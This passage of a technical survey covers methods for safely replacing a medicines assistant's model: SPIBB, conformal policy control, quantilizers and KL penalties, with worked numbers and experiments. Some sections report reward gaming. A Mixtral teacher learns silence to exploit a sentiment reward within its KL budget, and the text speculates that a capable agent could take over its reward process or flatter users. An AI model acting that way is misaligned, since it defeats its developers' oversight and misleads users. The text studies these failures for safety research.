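SPIBB needs the baseline's probabilities in order to copy them. The company can compute them if the baseline is a language model, but if pharmacists have been answering the questions, the records contain only what they did. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates the probability of each action in a state by how often it was taken there. If pharmacists asked for the dose in 50 of 1,000 recorded visits to a state, the estimate is 0.05. For a state with no records, all actions get the same probability.

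Some guarantee relative to the true baseline remains, but the permitted loss grows by

2R/(1 − γ) × √((3SA + 4 log(1/δ′))/(2n))

and the failure probability rises from δ to δ + 2δ′. Here R is the largest reward for one action and n is the number of recorded runs, such as complete conversations. The number of individual replies doesn't matter, because the replies within one conversation depend on each other. For 50 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and δ′ = 0.05, the extra loss is about 16 with 2,000 runs, on problems where the most a policy can earn is 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 49 million runs.

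No choice of threshold removes this term. Simão and colleagues explain that if one did, a company with no records could pretend that its empty dataset came from an optimal policy and get a guarantee of doing as well as that policy.

In practice, estimating the baseline hurt performance much less than the bound suggests. On random problems, SPIBB did slightly better on average with the estimated baseline than with the true one. In the worst 1% of cases, it did worse with the estimate when there were few recorded runs, and about equally well with either baseline from around 100 runs. On the helicopter task, where the baseline scored 2.27 on average, Simão and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the baseline and repeated each test with 1,000 sets of records.

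| Method | 3,000 steps: beat the baseline | 3,000 steps: worst 1% scored below | 10,000 steps: beat the baseline | 10,000 steps: worst 1% scored below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 0.2% | 0.75 | 3.2% | 1.34 |
| SPIBB, true baseline | 92.8% | 1.90 | 99.2% | 2.39 |
| SPIBB, imitated baseline | 58.2% | 1.43 | 97.3% | 2.15 |
| Soft SPIBB, true baseline | 99.0% | 2.31 | 100% | 2.82 |
| Soft SPIBB, imitated baseline | 76.0% | 1.71 | 99.6% | 2.47 |
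| Ordinary neural learner | 0.1% | −1.00 | 7.6% | −1.00 |

The company would lose little by not knowing the baseline's probabilities if it had 10,000 steps. With 3,000, about two in five SPIBB policies trained from an imitated baseline failed to beat the original, although they were still far better than the ordinary learner's.

### Better than the baseline can still be dangerous

All of these methods compare a new policy's reward with the baseline's. Jagerman and colleagues assume that the baseline's actions carry no risk, and safe policy improvement relies on the same assumption. If the baseline is the model whose dangerous answers the pharmacist found, a new policy can earn more reward than the baseline without being any safer.

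SPIBB can preserve a known fault in the baseline. Suppose that in some state the baseline recommends a double dose 1% of the time, and the records contain eight such replies, all of which harmed the user. Eight is below the threshold of 100, so the new policy also recommends the double dose 1% of the time. The threshold applies to failures as well as successes, so SPIBB doesn't learn from these eight harmful replies. The variant that is allowed to lower the probability of rare actions would stop recommending the double dose, but it has no safety proof.

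*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) therefore treats safety as a separate requirement. It adds a shield, which removes any action not shown to be safe, and then improves the policy using only the remaining actions. In the paper's experiments, the shield also improved average and worst-case performance, especially when there were few records. But building the shield requires knowing which states are unsafe, and the baseline's rewards don't contain that information. For the medicines assistant, somebody would first have to define which states are dangerous, and the baseline's records would have to show which replies lead to them.

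## Conformal policy control for untested policies

If reviewers have marked the dangerous replies in the baseline's records, a company can estimate a candidate's harm by importance weighting, just as it estimates reward. Prinster and colleagues' method, conformal policy control, uses such estimates to build a policy between the baseline and the candidate. The company sets a risk limit ρ, and the method moves the policy as far towards the candidate as the evidence in the records allows. The company doesn't have to show users any of the candidate's replies beforehand.

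### Picking the boldest candidate that looks safe

Estimating the risk of many candidates and deploying the boldest one whose estimate is within the limit can lead a company to deploy an unsafe model. Suppose the limit is 2% and the company has 20 candidates, each of which actually gives dangerous advice in 3% of its replies. The company checks 1,000 replies from each. A single candidate has only about a 3% chance of looking safe, with 20 or fewer dangerous replies, but the chance that at least one of the 20 looks safe is about 50%.

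Each estimate is correct on average, but choosing among candidates introduces bias because it favours those whose risk the data happen to understate. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. It also affects a company with only one candidate if the company can adjust how bold that candidate is and keeps the boldest version that passes.

Developers usually control a model's boldness with a training setting, such as a penalty for moving away from the baseline. They can't tell from the size of the penalty whether the model will give dangerous advice in one reply out of a hundred or in five, so the company has to try different values, and each try may expose users to a harmful version. Prinster and colleagues point out that much of this trial and error is unnecessary. The company doesn't know how a given reply will affect a user, but it knows exactly how likely each model is to send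 that reply. If the users and their requests stay the same, these probabilities are the only thing that changes when the company switches models.

### The clipped policy

The method limits the candidate's probabilities to a multiple β of the baseline's:

new policy ∝ min(candidate, β × baseline)

The sign ∝ means the system rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a user asks about an overdose and there are three possible replies: refer the user to a pharmacist, explain the general risks, or recommend a dose. The baseline's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the candidate's are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Recommending a dose is the only harmful reply, with a loss of 1.

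With β = 2, the caps are 1.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Taking the smaller number each time gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 0.5. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the risk is 0.4. With β = 0.5, the same steps give a risk of 0.2.

| β | Probabilities after rescaling | Risk if recommending a dose is harmful | Risk if explaining the risks is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/7 or less (the baseline) | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
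| 0.5 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 7 or more (the candidate) | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Because of the rescaling, β is not the final limit on how much more likely a reply can become. At β = 0.5, the new policy still recommends a dose twice as often as the baseline does. (Quantilizers, an older proposal, also cap a new policy at a multiple of a trusted one, but somebody has to fix the multiple beforehand.)

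The last column of the table shows that a policy between two acceptable models can be riskier than either. If explaining the risks were the harmful reply, both models would have a risk of 0.2, but the policy halfway between them would have a risk of 0.5. Clipping lowers the probability of the replies on which the models disagree, which leaves more probability for the reply on which they agree. The company therefore can't assume that risk rises steadily with β.

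### Conformal risk control

Prinster and colleagues choose β by adapting conformal risk control. Conformal methods use past cases with known outcomes (the calibration set) to adjust a model's output so that a guarantee holds for the next case, even if the model is inaccurate. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) develops the version for expected loss.

Suppose software gives every draft reply a danger score, and the medicines assistant sends a referral instead whenever the score is above a threshold. A stricter threshold can only remove dangerous replies. The company has n rated drafts, and no loss can exceed B. It picks the least strict threshold for which

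(sum of the losses on the n cases + B)/(n + 1) ≤ ρ

The extra B accounts for the next case, whose loss is still unknown. With 999 drafts, B = 1 and ρ = 0.02, the threshold may let through at most 19 dangerous replies, because (19 + 1)/1,000 = 0.02. With 49 drafts, it may let through none. With fewer than 49, the company can't meet the condition and has to use the strictest threshold.

The proof uses a hypothetical company that already knows the next case and chooses the least strict threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most ρ. If the cases come in random order, the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is also at most ρ. The real company assumes the next case will have the largest possible loss, so its threshold is at least as strict as the hypothetical company's. A stricter threshold can't increase the loss, so the same bound holds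 for the real company.

Under mild conditions, the expected loss is also at least ρ − 2B/(n + 1), or 0.018 with 999 drafts, so the method isn't overly cautious. The allowance can still leave part of the permitted risk unused, and *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) adds a step that uses the rest.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, with a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels the model missed. They calibrated on 1,000 images, measured the share missed on the other 781, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. The average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. This average is within the limit, but with that much spread, a large minority of the splits must have exceeded 10%, partly because 781 images give an imprecise measurement.

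The proof fails if a stricter setting can increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to B, whatever limit the company has set. They fix this by replacing each case's loss at a given setting with the case's highest loss at that setting or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but makes the method too cautious unless the losses already fall almost steadily as the setting gets stricter. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the guarantee from the average to the worst share of cases, which would suit overdoses better, but it still requires that stricter settings never increase the loss.

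### Searching outwards from the baseline

A danger threshold changes which replies a user gets, so the loss on a recorded case depends on the threshold. With β, the loss of a recorded reply is fixed, because no value of β makes a wrong dose less wrong. What β changes is how often such replies occur. Each record therefore gets a weight w, the clipped policy's probability of the reply divided by the baseline's, and the condition becomes

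(Σ wᵢ × ℓᵢ + w_max × B)/(Σ wᵢ + w_max) ≤ ρ

Here ℓᵢ is the loss in record i, and w_max is the largest weight the next reply could have. The algorithm starts with the smallest β, which reproduces the baseline, and increases it step by step. It stops at the first β that breaks the condition and uses the previous one.

Suppose the company has 1,000 records of the overdose question, with 700 referrals, 200 explanations and 100 recommended doses, and sets ρ at 0.2. At β = 0.5, referrals have a weight of 0.57 and the other two replies have a weight of 2. The estimate is (100 × 2 + 2)/1,002, or 0.2016, which is slightly above ρ, so the search ends at about β = 0.49, with a true risk of 0.198. With only 50 records in the same proportions, the allowance for the next reply raises the estimate more, and the search ends at β = 0.36, with a true risk of 0.17. With ten records, it ends at β = 0.17, where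 the true risk is barely above the baseline's.

Because every smaller β must also pass, the algorithm can't skip a range of unsafe β values to reach a bold policy that looks safe by luck. This requirement sometimes rules out a good policy. If explaining the risks were the harmful reply and ρ were 0.3, the search would stop near β = 0.27 and never reach the candidate, although the candidate's risk is only 0.2.

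### Sending replies from the clipped policy

To rescale the probabilities directly, the system would have to add them up over every possible reply, which is impossible for text. Rejection sampling avoids this. The baseline drafts a reply, and the system sends it with probability

min(likelihood ratio/β, 1)

Otherwise it discards the draft and requests another. At β = 0.5, a referral has a likelihood ratio of 1/7, so the system sends it 29% of the time. It always sends drafts that are not referrals. On average it sends half of all drafts, and those it sends follow the probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 exactly.

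The candidate can write the drafts instead, and the system then sends each one with probability min(1, β/likelihood ratio). This is more efficient for large β. At β = 2, the system keeps half of the candidate's drafts but would keep only a quarter of the baseline's. At β = 0.5, it keeps a quarter of the candidate's drafts but would keep half of the baseline's.

The system does all this while answering requests, so the company can change ρ without retraining either model. The company also doesn't need to know how the candidate was trained, and could use one from another developer as long as the system can compute the probabilities. Once the clipped policy is running, its replies become new records, and the company can train the next candidate on some of them and calibrate on the rest.

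### The guarantee and its extra term

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the next reply is at most

ρ + max(ρ, B − ρ) × ε

where ε is the average relative change in β when the company replaces one calibration record with another. If β would go from 0.50 to 0.51, the relative change is 2%.

The extra term is there because searching from the safe end doesn't remove all of the selection bias. The paper gives a three-case example for a related method in which the setting affects the loss directly. In one version, the limit is 0.1 and no loss exceeds 0.15. Whichever two cases the company calibrates on, the search stops at the setting where the third case has a loss of 0.15, so the expected loss is 0.15, which is 50% above the limit. This can happen only because the chosen setting depends so heavily on which cases are in the calibration set.

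With the 1,000 records of the overdose question, swapping one record for another changes β by at most about 2.5%. If the average change were that large, the bound would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.22. With 50 records, a single swap can change β by more than half, and an average change of 20% would raise the bound to 0.36. The added term is larger relative to ρ when ρ is small. For example, if ρ = 0.02, an average change of 1% raises the bound to almost 0.03.

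Prinster and colleagues don't report ε for any of their experiments, so the number the theorem guarantees there is unknown. A company could estimate how much a swap would change β and calibrate to a lower limit to compensate. Prinster and colleagues prove that such a correction works for the related method and expect an analogous result for policy control.

The theorem requires the policy to change smoothly with β, but it assumes nothing about how harm varies from one reply to another. Clipping ensures this smoothness, because doubling β changes the probability of any reply by at most a factor of two.

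### What the company has to know

The baseline's expected loss must be at most ρ, because the search starts from the baseline and the system falls back on it. Prinster and colleagues consider this requirement less demanding than it sounds, because a company that knows little can choose a loose limit that almost any baseline meets. The company then gets an equally loose guarantee.

The company also has to know both models' probabilities for every reply, and each model must be able to produce any reply the other can. Many services block unlikely tokens, which breaks the second condition. Mixing a small share of the baseline into the candidate lets the candidate produce every reply the baseline can, but the baseline may also have to stop blocking tokens.

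The mix of requests must also stay the same. If a flu epidemic doubles the share of questions about children's doses, the old records no longer represent what users ask. The paper suggests recalibrating and using statistical monitoring to detect such changes.

Even when all of this holds, the guarantee applies to the average risk over requests and over the calibration sets that the company might have collected. One group of users can therefore face a higher risk. The set that the company did collect may also, by chance, allow too large a β, as in the polyp test.

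Prinster and colleagues compare their method with Seldonian algorithms, which return a policy only if it meets the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee protects better against an unlucky calibration set. But clipping can make an existing unsafe model acceptable, for example by turning a candidate with a risk of 0.7 into a policy with a risk of 0.2, which a Seldonian algorithm can't do.

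### The weights in theory and in practice

The theorem requires exact weights, which are much harder to compute when the records come from several policies, each of which depended on earlier records. The exact formula adds up the probabilities of every order in which the records could have arrived, and 20 records have more than two quintillion possible orders.

The practical algorithm treats all past records as independent draws from a single mixture of the earlier policies. This is exact in the first round, when every record comes from the baseline, but an approximation from the second round on. The algorithm also estimates w_max as the largest weight in a sample of the candidate's replies, so it can miss a rare reply with a larger weight. The allowance for the next reply would then be too small, and the policy could depart further from the baseline than the theorem permits. Evidence that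 the algorithm stays within its limit therefore has to come from experiments.

### Filtering medical claims

The experiment closest to the medicines assistant tested the related method, a version of conformal risk control for losses that can rise as a setting gets stricter, rather than policy control itself. Prinster and colleagues used about 4,850 medical questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered them, GPT-4o had split the answers into single claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had checked each claim against a reference answer. The method removed claims whose confidence score was below a threshold. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false.

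Raising the threshold can increase this loss. Suppose an answer contains four claims, and only the one with the highest confidence score is false. Then 25% of the claims are false. A threshold that keeps only the highest-scoring claim raises this to 100%.

The researchers tried 20 limits between 0.5% and 10%. Averaged over 25 random splits, the share of false claims never exceeded the limit. The method also kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often many more. One alternative was the repair by Angelopoulos and colleagues, which counts each answer at its own worst case even though different answers have their worst cases at different thresholds. The other gives a high-probability guarantee, which requires more caution.

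The results show that a company can filter an existing model's claims effectively. The experiment used only one model, so it did not test how to shift from an old model to a new one. The results also depend on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which counted a claim as true if the reference answer supported it. The loss would not include a dangerous claim that GPT-3.5-Turbo accepted.

### Choosing what to measure next

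Policy control itself was first tested on a task called active learning, in which an algorithm picks the data it will learn from. 

The researchers used three datasets, on robot arm movements, aircraft wing noise, and people's use of medical care. The candidate favoured the records its model was most uncertain about. The baseline was the distribution that supplied the first 48 records, most of which were typical.

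None of the datasets contained a real safety constraint, so the researchers created an artificial one. Unusual records were likely to violate it, and the candidate policy tended to select those records because it favored exploration. With the limit set at 0.2, policy control kept the share of violations at that level while the model's predictions improved. On some datasets, the predictions became more accurate than they did without control.

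Each run had only ten rounds with one new record per round, so a limit of 0.2 allowed about two violations per run. The calibration set began with about ten records. With so few records, replacing one could change β a lot, and the theorem alone probably guarantees very little. The observed results are more encouraging than the proven bound.

### Designing sequences with a small language model

The largest test used a language model with 14 million parameters on a task that imitated protein design. The model had to write sequences of 32 tokens, from a vocabulary of 32, that contained four hidden patterns. Some pairs of neighbouring tokens were forbidden, and any sequence containing one was infeasible, like a protein that no laboratory can produce.

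A genetic algorithm generated about 100,000 scored sequences. Prinster and colleagues trained the baseline on pairs from this set, each containing a sequence and a better version of it. They then improved the model over 20 rounds with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two outputs. They chose DPO because earlier work found that it produces many infeasible sequences.

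Without control, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80%. With policy control, the researchers could set this share through ρ, and the sequences still improved over time. Limits above 0.6 gave slightly better results than no control.

The likely reason is that an infeasible sequence uses up an evaluation without showing how good a feasible one would be. If 80 of 100 sequences are infeasible, the model learns from 20. With a limit of 0.7, it learns from at least 30 on average. In the active learning task, records that broke the constraint had noisier labels, so avoiding them also gave the model better data. A very strict limit loses this advantage because it keeps the policy too close to the baseline to find anything new.

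A fourth test compared policy control with a standard method for optimising an unknown function under an unknown constraint. With a violation limit of 0.4, policy control stayed well below the limit in all three versions of the test, while the standard method went far above it each time. Adjusting how randomly the standard method explores changed its violation rate only a little. Policy control found solutions that were as good as the standard method's or slightly better.

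Control improves results only if harmful actions are a waste of effort. This may not be true of a medicines assistant. A dangerous answer can show the developers a fault they didn't know about, and a popular but risky answer may earn a high reward.

### Long replies and rare harms

A deployed assistant writes replies of several hundred tokens, so the likelihood ratios become as extreme as they do in off-policy evaluation. With the factor of 1.14 per token from the mathematics example, a typical draft from the candidate has a ratio of about 66 after 32 tokens. At β = 1, the system would send about one such draft in 66, which is slow but possible. The ratio grows to about 490,000 over 100 tokens and about 10¹⁷ over 300. If the baseline writes the drafts instead, their ratios are very small, so the system would reject nearly all of them unless β is so small that the policy hardly differs from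 the baseline. Prinster and colleagues describe other ways of sampling, but they didn't test any of them on long replies from a large model.

The company could apply the method to a few types of reply, as the health coach's developers did when they evaluated the coach. The ratios would then be small. But the records only show how dangerous the baseline's detailed answers are. The candidate's detailed answers may carry a different risk, and the weights can't correct for that.

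The tests of policy control also used limits of 0.2 or more, and software could check immediately whether an action had broken the constraint. A medicines service would want a much lower limit, and its harms may take weeks to appear. For ρ = 0.0001 and a largest weight of 10, the allowance for the next reply alone requires about 100,000 records. Pharmacists would have to rate them all, and the method would return to the baseline if they found more than a few dangerous replies.

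## Baselines that may themselves be unsafe

Conformal policy control needs a baseline whose risk is acceptable, and a company may not have one. Its model may imitate the people it trusts imperfectly, or may be reliable only on familiar questions. The company may also have several models and not know which are safe.

### Quantilizers

Suppose the company trusts its pharmacists but no model. The pharmacists can't answer every request, so the company trains a model to imitate them and uses it as the baseline. The company then wants a candidate that earns more reward than the baseline without straying far from it.

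Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers for this kind of problem in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the baseline's possible actions by expected reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their probabilities under the baseline. With q = 0.1, the assistant could draft 100 replies with the baseline, rank them by predicted user rating, and send one picked at random from the top ten.

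Actions in the top tenth become ten times as likely as under the baseline, and all others become impossible, apart from an adjustment for ties at the cutoff. No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as before. If losses can't be negative, this limits the expected loss:

Σ quantilizer(a) × ℓ(a) ≤ Σ (baseline(a)/q) × ℓ(a) = (1/q) × baseline's expected loss

On average, a 0.1-quantilizer does at most ten times as much harm as its baseline, and a 0.01-quantilizer does at most 100 times as much. *New paper* (2015), a summary by MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, adds that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

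The company has to know how often the baseline gives dangerous replies, though not which replies they are. If it assumes a rate of one in 10,000 requests, it will calculate a bound of one in 1,000 for q = 0.1. But if the true rate is one in 100, the actual bound is one in ten. The quantilizer reaches that bound when all the dangerous replies are rated in the top tenth, for example because users like confident advice about doses. If ratings were unrelated to danger, the rate would stay at one in 100.

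Reviewers would probably notice an error this large, but to confirm that no more than one in 10,000 replies is dangerous, they would have to check about 30,000 replies and find no dangerous ones.

The probability ratios multiply over repeated choices, as in off-policy evaluation. If each of ten replies is drawn from the top tenth, the sequence can be ten billion times as likely as under the baseline. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers do badly.

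*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee can also fail if hidden benefits offset hidden harms in the baseline's average. Suppose the copy's replies have effects that the ratings miss, with 90% doing good worth 1 each and 10% doing harm worth −9 each. These effects average zero, so the copy looks harmless. If the harmful 10% are also the highest rated, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses only from them, and its hidden effects average −9. When hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation has a guarantee. A company can avoid this problem by measuring harm separately, so that benefits to some users can't cancel it.

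Carey trained neural networks to imitate the best of a set of recorded episodes, so the quantilizers he tested were themselves imperfect copies. In one of three simulated tasks, a robot had to hop forwards without falling, but it was rewarded for leaning forwards. Agents that maximised the faulty rewards did badly at the real goal in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation, the 0.01-quantilizer did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task in which the theory gives a guarantee. The tests therefore support quantilizing over maximising a faulty reward, but they are weak evidence that it improves on imitation.

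A copy can also be too poor to be useful. *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a human would, so its imitation of a human usually fails to solve them. If the imitation succeeds once in a million attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer built on it succeeds at most once in 100,000.

### KL penalties towards a baseline

Developers of language models usually use a softer limit, the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio over the new policy's own actions:

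KL(new ‖ baseline) = Σ new(a) × ln(new(a)/baseline(a))

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If in 10% of its replies the baseline first asks which other medicines the user takes, and the new policy does so in 50%, the divergence is 0.5 × ln 5 + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats.

Training then maximises the reward minus a penalty proportional to this divergence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the optimal policy. If the penalty has a weight of 1, it is

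new(a) ∝ baseline(a) × exp(reward(a))

In this view, the baseline is a prior belief and the reward is evidence. A faulty reward is false evidence, and enough of it can outweigh the prior. If the baseline gives a certain reply once in 10,000 requests and that reply scores 10 points higher than any other, its weight is multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The new policy then gives that reply 69% of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer could give it at most once in 1,000 requests.

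A KL penalty reliably prevents only the actions that the baseline never takes. If the baseline's probability for an action is exactly zero, giving that action any probability makes the divergence infinite. The pharmacists may never recommend a double dose, but a model trained to predict them usually gives that recommendation a probability above zero.

### Why staying close to a predictive copy may not be enough

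*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this difference can make a KL limit ineffective. Ordinary training penalises the copy heavily for giving too little probability to something the pharmacists did, but hardly penalises it for giving a small probability to something they never do. If the copy recommends a double dose 1% of the time, its divergence score gets worse by only about 0.01 nats. A candidate that matches the copy exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the pharmacists, who never recommend one.

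More training data might seem to solve this, so Cohen and colleagues study an ideal copy that makes the best possible use of its data. It uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that no computer can carry out. The method considers every computable explanation of the data and starts by giving each one a weight that halves with every additional bit in its program. It then updates the weights as data arrive. The argument works like this:

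1. Take any program that predicts the pharmacists well, and add an instruction to maximise the reward after some event E. Suppose the instruction takes 20 bits.
2. The longer program starts with about a millionth of the original program's weight.
3. If E has never happened, both programs have made the same predictions. The records can't favour one over the other, however many there are.
4. When E happens, the copy therefore gives the reward-maximising behaviour a probability of at least about one in a million.
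5. A candidate can switch to that behaviour at a total cost of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats. After the switch, the copy starts to expect the new behaviour, so continuing it costs little.

The real instruction would take more than 20 bits, because it has to define the reward, the event and a search for a good policy. But the number of bits doesn't grow in proportion to how long the candidate keeps up the behaviour. The event E can be anything simple and new, such as the first question about a medicine approved last week. As the records grow, fewer simple events are still new, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A larger set of records therefore hardly raises the safe KL limit.

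The theorem shows that a policy with nearly the highest possible reward can satisfy the limit. This is dangerous only if such a policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues think it may be harmful when the agent is very capable, because the agent could get the most reward by taking control of the process that assigns it. A less capable assistant could do harm more simply, by telling users what they want to hear.

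Other measures of distance don't necessarily help. Total variation distance adds up the absolute changes in probability. Under any limit on this distance, a model gets the most reward by shifting probability to the actions with the highest reward, even if the baseline never takes them. So the limit can fail even when the company has a perfect copy.

### An experiment with a silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model without chat training. One copy of the model wrote a student's lines in a conversation. The candidate, which started as the same model, wrote the teacher's lines and got a reward between 0 and 1 for the positive sentiment of each student reply. The KL limit for the whole 256-token conversation was 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

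The candidate learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and the sentiment model scored each empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Empty turns are short, so more of them fit into a conversation and the total reward was high. The candidate used most of its KL budget in the first few turns. Once both sides had fallen silent, the original model assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent added almost no KL divergence. With a budget of 20 nats, the candidate also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for even more empty turns.

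In pairwise comparisons of conversations, GPT-3.5-turbo chose the original teacher over the 10-nat candidate in about 85% of cases and over the 20-nat candidate in about 89%.

With a budget of 10 nats, a candidate can always do something that the baseline does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. They conclude that the candidate was probably further from real teachers than from the model that imitated them.

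Longer conversations with the same total budget didn't bring the candidate closer to the original. Empty turns were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The average divergence per token fell in both cases, so a developer who watched only that number would have thought the candidate was behaving more normally.

The experiment is good evidence that a small initial divergence by the candidate can cause a lasting change of behaviour. It is weaker evidence for the theory behind the argument. Language models tend to continue whatever pattern is already in the text, which could explain the result without assuming ideal prediction. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that the simplicity of silence doesn't come from its high reward, so the test doesn't confirm the link between simplicity and reward that the theorem relies on. The researchers left out one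 of the four 10-nat runs because the candidate hadn't learned to earn much reward, so the results describe only candidates that trained successfully.

One objection is that the theorem concerns a predictor nobody can build, and that a real copy might rule out strange behaviour more firmly than the ideal one does. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction is an idealisation of careful, open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a reason to worry about better predictors in general. This warning seems right, but a company can't use it to work out how large a KL budget its present model can safely have.

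### A copy that asks for help

As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues suggest using an imitator from a 2022 paper by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the pharmacists' behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these explanations gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

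| Explanation | Answer in detail | Refer to a pharmacist | Recommend a double dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Cautious copy | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 |

In this example, the copy asks for help 30% of the time. It never recommends a double dose, because two of the explanations rule that out. An ordinary copy would average the three explanations and give the double dose a small probability.

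If the true explanation is in the set, the cautious copy never gives an action more probability than the pharmacists do. A policy's divergence from the copy is then at least as large as its divergence from the pharmacists, so limiting its divergence from the copy also limits its divergence from the pharmacists. The policy still cannot do anything the pharmacists never do.

The true explanation stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ if the threshold for dropping explanations is below δ times the true explanation's starting weight. With δ = 0.05 and a starting weight of one in a million, the threshold must be below one in 20 million. The set may then contain many conflicting explanations, which would lead to many requests for help.

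Requests for help become rarer over time. The 2022 paper proved that the cubes of the probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum, even over an infinite run, so the expected number of requests grows no faster than the ⅔ power of the number of steps. If the number of steps grows a thousandfold, the bound grows only a hundredfold.

Nobody knows how to build a practical version of this imitator. Cohen and colleagues mention a group of separately trained models as a possible step, but they are reluctant to recommend it where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same plausible explanation. The method would also hold back a candidate that outperforms the pharmacists by doing things they would never do.

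### Acting only on familiar requests

The company's existing model may be trustworthy on the questions it has handled for years and dangerous on others. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study this case for a system that cannot ask for help. On each request, the system either runs its existing policy or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. Acting gives a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative.

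Budget methods fail when there is no limit to the harm a single answer can do, because no amount of saved budget is sure to cover it. The system can't find out which actions are catastrophic by trying them, so it needs another source of information.

Liaw and Plaut get this information from similarity. They describe each request by n numbers, with the most familiar kind of request at the origin, and use the distance from the origin as a measure of how unfamiliar a request is. They assume that:

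- acting has a positive expected reward at the origin;
- the expected reward of acting changes by at most L per unit of distance between requests;
- requests are independent draws from one fixed distribution;
- random noise in the rewards rarely takes extreme values;
- the operator knows L, the noise level and the number of requests T.

With L = 1, a request at distance 3 has an expected reward above −3, while one at distance 1,000 could have a reward of almost −1,000. Regret in this setting compares the system with one that always knows whether to act or abstain.

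Liaw and Plaut prove that an algorithm that always acts on the first request can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar requests are common enough to make the average distance infinite. Standard bandit algorithms always act on the first request because they start by trying every option.

Caution doesn't help if every request is far from the origin. Suppose 1,000 requests all lie at distance 1,000 and L is 1. Acting might always earn 1 or always earn −999. A system that acts once loses 999 in the bad case, and one that never acts misses out on 1,000 in the good case. No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of requests in this case.

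Their algorithm therefore sets a trusted region around the origin, with a radius of ln T, and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cubes and records the average reward in each. It acts in a cube until the evidence shows that acting there is harmful, and then abstains in that cube for the rest of the run. Its expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T)

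where σ measures the noise. The first term comes from learning inside the region, and the second from the good answers lost by abstaining outside it. Both grow more slowly than T for any fixed distribution of requests, so the average regret per request goes to zero.

This takes an extremely long time. With only two features, and leaving out L and σ, the first term is T^(3/4) × (ln T)³. For a million requests that is about 83 million, while a system that always abstained would lose at most a million. The term falls below T only at around 10²⁰ requests. Each additional feature makes the bound worse, and questions in ordinary language need far more than two. Liaw and Plaut accept that the bound is mostly meaningful for problems with few features.

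Inside the trusted region, the system treats an unsafe kind of answer as safe until the evidence shows otherwise. If acting in one cube has an average reward of −4, then with L = 1, σ = 1, two features and a million requests, the formula allows about 14 such answers before the algorithm stops, ignoring a constant factor. That many may be tolerable for poor advice about cough syrup, but not for poor advice about overdoses.

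The region also grows with how long the company plans to run the system. Its radius is about 14 for a million requests and about 21 for a billion. With L = 1, the worst expected reward that the algorithm might accept falls from about −14 to about −21, because a longer run spreads the loss over more requests. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any error in their model is reparable if the run is long enough.

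The similarity assumption is hard to justify for the medicines assistant because questions that look alike can need different answers, which also made its records hard to group. Abstaining can also be harmful, since a user who has taken too many tablets and gets no reply may be slower to get help.

### Abstaining compared with asking a mentor

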